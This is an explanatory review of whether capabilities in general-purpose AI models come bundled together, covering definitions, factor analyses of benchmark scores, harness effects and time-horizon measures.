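# Whether capabilities bundle together in general-purpose AI systems: evidence and measurement

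## What it means for capabilities to come bundled

A general-purpose AI model is one set of trained weights (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns) meant for many distinct tasks. For example, the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude write code, answer chemistry questions, read images and operate other software, though not all equally well. "Bundling" refers to several claims about how closely these abilities are linked.

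In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. When testers directed it to attack and gave it network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely finish beginner-level exercises. Should someone who knows only this about the model expect it to plan a chemical synthesis, drive a car through a city, or divide a job with other AI agents? If abilities come as a package, a strong result in one domain is a reason to expect strength in the others; otherwise, every domain needs its own tests.

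### Which thing has the capability

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, tried to make that wording measurable. They started from 14 cognitive abilities and kept the four they considered most pertinent: attention and search, comprehension and expression, abstraction and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The abilities they left out include navigation, social interaction and sensorimotor skill. They argue that sensorimotor skill matters for acting in the physical world, but that many demanding cognitive tasks don't require it. A model could therefore qualify as general-purpose under their scheme without passing any direct test of driving or teamwork.

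A specialist model is one that its developers trained, or heavily adapted, for a single domain. Some models are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to several other tasks, but it is a specialist under the definition used here.

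A capability is what a model can do under good conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes. The "tried" condition separates having an ability from displaying it, since a model that refuses to write an attack program, or fails because the prompt is badly worded, may still be able to do the task. Conversely, a model that memorised the test questions during training can score well without having the skill.

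A test score is therefore only an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the theory behind the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, contrasts a plain average over questions with an estimate of mastery over a list of named skills. These are different quantities and cannot be compared directly.

Elicitation is the tester's use of prompts, tools, compute and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. Much of it happens through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. Burden and colleagues call a language model without any interface an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it an instruction.

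A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the scaffold used to test it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% with that second harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for Sol.

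This matters for bundling because testers rarely put equal work into every domain. A model tested with a polished scaffold for coding and a makeshift one for driving will look better at coding, partly because of the difference in scaffolds.

Product names add a further complication because they don't always correspond to single models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, with mini versions that take over once a user reaches the usage limit. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless treat GPT-5 as a single model and ChatGPT as the system that combines several. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

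Fable 5 also passes some requests to other models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it sent certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A later Anthropic support page lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cyber techniques. A user who asks "Fable" a history question, a restricted chemistry question and a hacking question may therefore get answers from three different sets of weights.

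Adapters also make it harder to say what counts as one model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one domain, that a developer attaches to an otherwise unchanged base model. Anyone who claims that "one model can do it" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the bare weights, the weights with a named scaffold or adapter, or the product as sold, because evidence about a product may not hold for any single set of weights inside it.

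### Four claims under one word

With the unit fixed, "these capabilities come bundled" can still mean four things.

- *Coexistence*: one model performs several distinct tasks at a stated level. To test it, give the same unit every task and compare each result with a threshold chosen beforehand.
- *Correlation across models*: models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others. This takes scores for many models on both tests, and preferably a comparison among models of similar size and date, since newer and larger models tend to improve on many things at once.
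- *Transfer*: training that improves one capability also improves another that nobody trained. Here only an experiment will do. Train one copy of a model on skill A, give a control copy the same amount of unrelated training, and measure skill B in both.
- *Inseparability*: a developer cannot remove or withhold one capability without damaging others. Remove skill A, check that it is gone and not merely hidden behind refusals, then measure skill B.

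Whether one model has two capabilities is a separate question from whether those capabilities are correlated across models. In an invented example, one company's model transcribes piano recordings into sheet music and fills in tax returns, both at a professional level, so the two capabilities coexist in that model. Across twenty other models, the two scores could still be unrelated because some companies bought music data and others bought tax data. Alternatively, the scores could rise together across those twenty models, from 5% to 30% on transcription and from 10% to 40% on tax returns. The correlation would then be very strong, but none of the twenty would do either job well enough to be useful.

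A strong correlation between scores does not establish transfer. If every company spends more each year on both piano and tax data, scores on both will rise together, even though training a copy of a model only on piano recordings may not improve its score on tax forms. Transfer can also exist without a correlation. Piano training might add three points on tax returns, but the correlation could be absent if the companies that spend most on music data spend least on tax data.

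Two skills might be inseparable because both depend on the same arithmetic inside the network. An engineer who deleted that arithmetic to stop the model filing tax returns would also ruin its ability to count beats. Yet more piano training need not raise the model's tax score if the arithmetic was already good enough. Conversely, piano training could improve the tax skill, and an engineer could still remove that skill without harming the piano skill. Transfer and inseparability are not wholly independent, since nobody can test inseparability in a model that lacks one of the skills. Both can also be one-way, so skill A may improve skill B, or be necessary for it, without the reverse being true.

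How separable a capability is also depends on whether the unit is the product or the model's weights. When Anthropic reroutes a chemistry request, it withholds a capability from the user but leaves the weights unchanged. The filters sometimes catch harmless requests, and Anthropic said they trigger, correctly or not, in under 5% of sessions on average. This is evidence about how separable chemistry is in a product, but it doesn't show whether anyone could remove chemistry from the weights with a similar effect on harmless requests.

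### A deep world and a contingent world

Published benchmark tables mostly provide evidence about how capabilities correlate. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a single statistical dimension captures much of the variation in benchmark scores across models, and set out two rival explanations for this pattern.

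In what the post calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers pay for all of that work because customers want models that do many things.

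The deep and contingent worlds can produce much the same scores. In the deep world, a model's score on a benchmark is roughly *λ* × *g* plus noise, where *g* is the model's general ability and *λ* is how strongly that benchmark depends on it. In the contingent world, the score depends on how much effort the developer put into that particular skill. If developers differ in total resources, *R*, but spend a similar share, *w*, on any given skill, the score is roughly *w* × *R* plus noise. The two expressions have the same form, so an analyst who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the hidden quantity behind them is general ability or total resources.

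If no developer has worked on a skill, so that its *w* is zero, performance on it should still rise with better models in the deep world but stay flat in the contingent world. Epoch AI proposes a similar test using an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what the developers' training data contained, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, in which the benchmarks that attract attention are the ones where top models do badly.

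The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at its game and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text and went on to beat specialist systems at many language tasks. For recent models, Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. After it removed the general dimension, a weaker pattern still set Anthropic's models apart. They were relatively strong at acting through software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern seems to reflect one company's priorities, which would not show up in a purely deep world, though Epoch AI considers it only a bit of evidence. It gives more weight to how heavily developers spend on specialised training data, but grants that such training might generalise well.

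By contrast, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model's hacking skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This claim of transfer comes from the model's developer, without a controlled comparison. It also concerns two closely related skills. Programming and breaking programs draw on mostly the same knowledge, so many people who think bundling is contingent would also expect transfer between them.

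The truth probably lies between the two, and Epoch AI allows for some generalisation. Capabilities can coexist and correlate in both worlds. The disagreement is about transfer, which [training experiments](#) can examine more directly than score tables can. If the world is mostly deep, progress on popular tasks brings progress on tasks that nobody is watching. If it is mostly contingent, capabilities will keep improving broadly only for as long as developers can afford each of them.

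### Why these four domains

Mathematics and programming are an easy test for bundling because both consist of text with answers that a machine can often check. Cyber-offence, chemistry, driving and coordination among agents have much less in common with one another.

| Domain | Main inputs | Feedback | Need for a body | Tolerance of error | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Code, terminal output, network replies | Fast, often automatic | None | Often high: failed attempts may cost little | Plentiful public code and security writing |
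| Chemistry | Text, molecular structures, instrument readings | Quick for exam questions, slow in the laboratory | None for planning; hands or a robot at the bench | High on paper, low with dangerous reagents | A large literature, with less on manual technique |
| Driving | Continuous video and other sensor data | Immediate, but serious failures are rare | A vehicle | Very low | Much of it in private driving logs |
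| Coordination | Messages and actions of other agents | Delayed and hard to credit to one agent | None | Varies; one agent's mistake can spread | Few public records of AI teams at work |

If bundling is contingent, feedback may matter most, because developers can train hardest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Carlini and colleagues note that software tools can very easily verify memory-safety flaws, a common class of bug. No comparable tool can verify that a team of agents divided its work well. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far improvements will carry over to domains where data is scarce or performance is hard to assess. They also describe current abilities as "jagged" because systems that excel at difficult problems still fail at some simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture.

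An embodied agent's skill at one physical task may not transfer to another. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, relay an argument by Felicia and colleagues that agents trained at one spatial scale fail at another, so practice at suturing would not help an agent plan a city. If that holds generally, an agent's steady handling of laboratory glassware is little reason to expect it to drive well. Lassiter and Bent also warn that "agent" has no standard definition. In what follows, it means a model inside a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal over several steps.

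Whether a system "can do" a task depends on how much error the task tolerates. Burden and colleagues follow a convention from psychometrics and rate a model by the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. A 50% success rate can be very useful to an attacker who can try again, but it is far too low for a self-driving car crossing junctions. The choice of threshold also matters within a single domain. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems they covered succeed 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Anyone claiming that capabilities coexist across these domains therefore has to state the reliability that each job requires.

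If scores in such different domains rose together, that would support the deep explanation better than scores rising together on another pair of text benchmarks, although a company that invested in all four domains would produce the same pattern. Failures are also hard to interpret. Burden and colleagues advise testers to match the test to the kinds of input a model was developed for, since a text-only model given the raw bytes of an audio file will almost certainly fail however well it reasons. A language model that cannot drive may lack judgement about traffic, or it may never have received information about the road in a form it could use.

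## Do benchmark scores rise together across models?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Developers and independent testers have published benchmark scores for thousands of models. In most of the large score tables that researchers have analysed since 2023, nearly every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, and a single general factor accounts for half or more of the variation. Part of this pattern arises because newer and larger models are better at almost everything, and researchers disagree about how much remains once they allow for that.

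### How analysts extract a general factor

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so the analyst rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each entry then shows how many standard deviations a model scored above or below the average for that benchmark.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means models that do well on one test tend to do worse on the other. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, which helps when the best models bunch together just below 100%. The results fill a square table called a correlation matrix. When every entry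 is positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found one in human test scores in 1904 and proposed "general intelligence" as the explanation.

Principal component analysis then condenses the matrix. The first component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, the second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Every rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

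The first principal component can explain much more of the variance in a set of test scores than any one test explains in another. Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. The first component weights them equally and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, which is 77.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.3 each. But models' scores on one test account for only 49% (0.7²) of the variance in their scores on another.

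Factor analysis splits each score into a part that the tests share and a part unique to that test, which includes measurement error, and models only the shared part. In the example, a single factor with a loading (its correlation with each test) of about 0.84 reproduces all the correlations in the matrix, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. This factor accounts for 70% of the total variance but 100% of the variance that the tests share (the common variance). The same matrix can therefore yield 77.5%, 70% or 100%, depending on the statistic, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

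Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so analysts use parallel analysis to decide how many components or factors are real. They generate many random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks as the data, then keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from most of the random tables, usually 95% of them. Kaiser's rule, an older shortcut, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 and tends to keep too many when the sample is small.

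Release dates can produce a general factor too. Suppose that each of the four tests also correlates at 0.7 with the date on which a model came out. The partial correlation between two tests, after removing whatever the date predicts about each, is

(0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.51 ≈ 0.41

Controlling for date reduces the first eigenvalue to about 2.24, or 56% of the variance. If the tests correlated with the date at 0.84 instead, the partial correlation would be almost zero and the general factor would disappear. A first component of 77.5% is therefore compatible with four tests that have nothing in common except that their scores improve over time.

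### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad benchmark suite. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers settled on three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They labelled these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

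Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and larger models scored higher on all three factors. However, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might impair another. Their study had barely more models than tasks, and their factor model fitted poorly by conventional standards, but a second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, also found three factors with similar meanings.

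A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found one strong general factor. It used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many entries there are slight variations on the same model, which would make the sample look larger than it is, so the researchers cut 3,862 entries to 591. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In human test batteries, correlations typically average 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

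This comparison probably exaggerates how unified the models' abilities are. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and the three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Longer tests also give more reliable scores, which raises correlations, and models can be given thousands of questions without fatigue affecting the results. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

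The researchers had expected four distinct abilities beneath the general factor, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They reached an acceptable fit by adding one smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and by allowing three pairs of similar tests to correlate more than the factors explained. The general factor is clear in their data, but they chose part of the structure beneath it after seeing the results.

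The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Parallel analysis of Ilić and Gignac's data pointed to one factor. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) summarises work by Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. These counts do not necessarily conflict, since a table can have one dominant dimension and several weaker ones, and a lenient rule will keep them all.

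### Epoch AI's correlations and its single index

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its own database, which includes the leading commercial models, and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI reverses these last two figures in its description of the method, and gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The order given here is the one that fits its conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them. In either order, whether two benchmarks share a category, such as coding, makes only a small difference to how well one predicts the other.

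Some of these correlations come from very few models, because Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 by chance about one time in fifteen. The correlations also depend on the period each benchmark covers. Scores from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models six years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

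High correlations between benchmarks are the justification for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to place models on a single scale of general capability. The index combines 41 benchmarks, but few models have taken most of them, so the method relies on overlaps. If one group of models has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, the results on B can be used to estimate how hard A is relative to C. A model gets a higher ECI score for doing well on harder benchmarks. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though the tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy to separate current ones.

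The median correlation between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its component benchmarks is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are partly circular because each benchmark is an input to the index. They show that one number summarises the scores well, but not that models have only one ability. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics.

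When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, the first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and among the most heavily weighted benchmarks they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems). Half the variance is a smaller share than Ilić and Gignac found, perhaps because Epoch AI's collection is more varied. It includes games, computer-aided design, video and the use of office software.

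The second component is the "Claudiness" pattern that sets Anthropic's models apart. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37), and its largest negative weights are on the video-understanding test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's. The component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using each model's five nearest neighbours, which may have exaggerated similarities among models from the same company.

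### How much of the factor is size or release date?

Parameter count is the most obvious hidden cause. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, it correlated with the general factor at 0.54, or 0.62 by rank, and most of the gain in the general factor came below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2025), examined what happens when size is removed from the comparison. It used data from 4,395 openly available models on 19 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language questions that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

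Kearns predicted each sub-task score from the model's parameter count, then correlated the prediction errors. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

In a standard factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concluded that such a general factor is best understood as a proxy for scale. The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because size leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained and an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Kearns also built a model in which size feeds into several abilities, and it produced three factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%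 of the common variance, instead of one dominant factor. But a version without size produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) after Kearns transformed the scores to account for lucky guesses and ceilings. In that comparison, the transformation seems to have removed the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size.

Companies seldom publish parameter counts for their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from a leaderboard published in July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It runs every model through the same harness, which avoids some of the problems of comparing scores from different scaffolds. Zhu's table had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results are based on the only 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

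The average rank correlation was 0.79. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, while random tables rarely produced one above 1.79. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis supported a single factor. Because a single factor always accounts for 100% of the common variance, Zhu extracted three so that the largest factor's share could vary. That share was 74.5%, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

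After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the largest factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set as a threshold beforehand. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each underlying model, the drop grew to 24.1 points. The date trend probably inflates the general factor, but these data cannot show by how much. Parallel analysis still supported one factor after the date adjustment.

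Adjusting for release date removes some real progress. Newer models have had more compute, better data and improved training methods, which have raised performance on many tasks at once. Whether to adjust depends on the question. Someone forecasting next year's models should leave the trend in, because those models will presumably benefit from it. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted figure, which shows whether the one that is better at coding is also likely to be better at science.

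### When one score is not enough

A second factor can be too weak to pass parallel analysis and still help predict scores. To test this, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used only each model's average score across the eleven, and another used its scores on three factors. Zhu recalculated the factors for each group of models used to fit the predictions, so that the models held back for checking could not affect the fit.

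The main prediction targets were four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work or multi-step tool use, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The simple average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors raised this to 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear, and it was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. The simple average did better with decision-tree methods, which fitted these data less well.

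These results support using a general score as a first estimate while expecting real exceptions. They show less about whether academic tests predict paid work, because when Zhu hid one of the four work-like benchmarks, the prediction could still use the other three. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four together.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked at answers to individual questions instead of total scores. They used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and two kinds of reasoning. They compared six possible structures:

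| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit (RMSEA) | Error on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability works through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these are related | 0.05 | 0.35 |
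| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated extra ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | As bifactor, but the extra abilities may be related | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which fitted the data well and had the lowest error on held-out answers. The correlated bifactor fitted the original data slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign that it was partly fitting noise. Treating the benchmarks as unrelated gave the worst fit.

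None of the six structures fully fit the data. Questions from different benchmarks were more closely related than any structure implied. Flexible structures still fit well after the researchers shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to which questions belong together, and a "reasoning" score may reflect abilities that the benchmark's designers did not intend to measure.

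The general factor rose steadily with model size, but some benchmark-specific abilities did not. The part of instruction-following that general ability could not explain had no significant relationship with size and depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on that part, but worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning through long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two. They compared existing models and did not train matched copies, so other differences between the models could also explain the result.

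Their results also bear on claims about which model is best overall. When the models were ranked by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Have reasoning models weakened the general factor?

In late 2024, developers began releasing models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor weakened when these models arrived. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and divided the models into four periods. The main comparison uses MMLU, competition mathematics, school-level word problems and short programming tasks. The first component captured 92% of the variance in the period from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following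 six months and 64% from September 2024 onwards.

The fall to 64% is not usable evidence that reasoning models broke up a general ability, because the figure comes from only four models. With so few, chance alone produces strong correlations. The squared correlation between two unrelated tests averages 1 / (*n* − 1) across *n* models, which is one third here. Four unrelated tests would typically give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that parallel analysis cannot be applied to this period and calls the apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

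An earlier decline is better supported. After adding GPQA Diamond to the four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. Reasoning models cannot have caused this drop because they came later. Krakauer attributes it to companies choosing different designs and specialities. Test ceilings may also have contributed, since average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when strong models score near the top of a test, random error makes up more of the remaining difference between them. Seven models per period are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

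Results from larger samples seem steadier. When Krakauer pooled all the models with complete scores on the original four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance ended at 93.3%. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, removing the trend over time lowered that share from 90% to 77%, but the component remained highly significant. Zhu's first component, from a much broader set of benchmarks in July 2026, captured 79.4%. The sets of benchmarks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but the figures make a collapse of the general factor unlikely.

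Krakauer also reports that capabilities trade off against one another once the general factor (the first component) is removed. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were then negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows from the arithmetic, because the first component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, and removing it was much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another, even if no ability has come at the expense of any other.

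After Krakauer removed the general component, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school word problems with programming (0.53). Removing the date trend instead left all ten correlations positive, and these two pairs were again the strongest. This suggests that harder reasoning tests share something that simpler step-by-step tests do not, although all the scores tend to rise together.

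### A general factor without a general ability

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a general factor implies a general ability. Krakauer draws on their distinction between psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern in test scores, and psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Two theories from that debate explain the pattern without a single cause.

Godfrey Thomson proposed one of them in 1916. In his account, every test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements of the mind, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 100 such elements and each test uses 70 chosen at random, any two tests will share about 49. If every element counts equally, their correlation is 49 / 70 = 0.7. This is the same correlation as in the four-test example, with the same first component of 77.5%, but nothing in this mind corresponds to a general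 ability.

Language benchmarks overlap in a similar way. Most require a model to understand written instructions, keep track of several facts and give its answer in a specified form. Scores on a science exam and a coding test may correlate partly because a model that misreads questions will do badly on both. If this is right, tasks that share more of these skills should correlate more strongly. Steering a car from video requires little reading of instructions, so driving performance might correlate only weakly with written exam scores.

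The other theory, mutualism, came from van der Maas and colleagues in 2006. They proposed that abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child to learn history and reading history enlarges the child's vocabulary. Take four skills, and let each have its own natural limit, *K*, which is unrelated to the limits of the others. Suppose that each skill, *x*, settles at its own limit plus a fifth of the combined level of the other three:

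*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.2 × (*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

If the limits vary by the same amount, any two skills will correlate at 0.67, even though their limits are uncorrelated. Something similar could happen while a language model trains. Getting better at reading code might help the model learn from mathematical text, and vice versa.

A single ability, Thomson's overlapping samples and mutualism can all produce nearly the same correlation matrix, but they imply different things about training. If there is a single ability, anything that raises it should raise every score. Under Thomson's account, practice on one task helps another only through the elements that both use. Under mutualism, a gain in one skill can spread to others that have little direct overlap with it, if the skills support one another during learning. We cannot tell from score tables which account is right, or whether the deep or the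 contingent explanation of bundling is correct.

### What the test batteries leave out

The benchmarks in these studies consist mostly of written questions, programming and software use. Ilić and Gignac had no test of spatial ability, which is partly why they avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence". Zhu's main analysis left out the leaderboard's one benchmark with images because including it would have cut the number of complete configurations from 96 to at most 66. Epoch AI's collection is the most varied, with video, games and simulated factory-building, but none of the benchmarks that dominate its two components involves driving or physical laboratory work.

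The benchmarks partly cover two of the four domains, cyber-offence and chemistry. Command-line tasks use some of the skills an attacker needs, and science exams such as GPQA test some knowledge of chemistry. Neither tests whether a model can break into a defended network or make a reaction work in the lab.

The benchmarks barely test coordination among agents. The nearest test is τ²-Bench, in which a model must solve a customer's problem together with a simulated user who can also take actions. Among the four work-like benchmarks in Zhu's battery, it had the weakest loading on the main factor (0.50, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78), and it was the only one for which the three factors gave no clear improvement in prediction. Because the interval is so wide, this is only a hint that working with others follows general scores less closely.

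Adding a driving test to one of these tables might not change the number of factors an analyst finds. If the driving test is uncorrelated with the four tests that correlate with one another at 0.7, the first eigenvalue stays at 3.1, which is now 62% of the variance across five tests. The driving test forms its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which parallel analysis would discard as noise given a realistic number of models. An analyst who looked only at the number of factors would still report one dominant general factor, even though a model's score on that factor would not predict how well the model drives.

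## Comparing domains on one scale

In September 2026, Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* listed GPT-6 Astra at 73.5% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, and 59.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. These scores don't show that Astra is better at desktop work than at command-line work, because the OSWorld tasks may be easier.

Correlations across models also can't show whether models are equally capable in two domains, because scores in both can rise together even when models are much better at one. To compare the domains, we need a unit that applies to both. The most common is how long a task takes a skilled person.

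### The time horizon

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long the model runs. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

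METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it obtains the figures. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount whenever the task length doubles:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

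Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the slope. The term log₂(*h* / *t*) is the number of times *t* must double to reach *h*. When *t* equals *h*, that number is zero and *p* is 50%.

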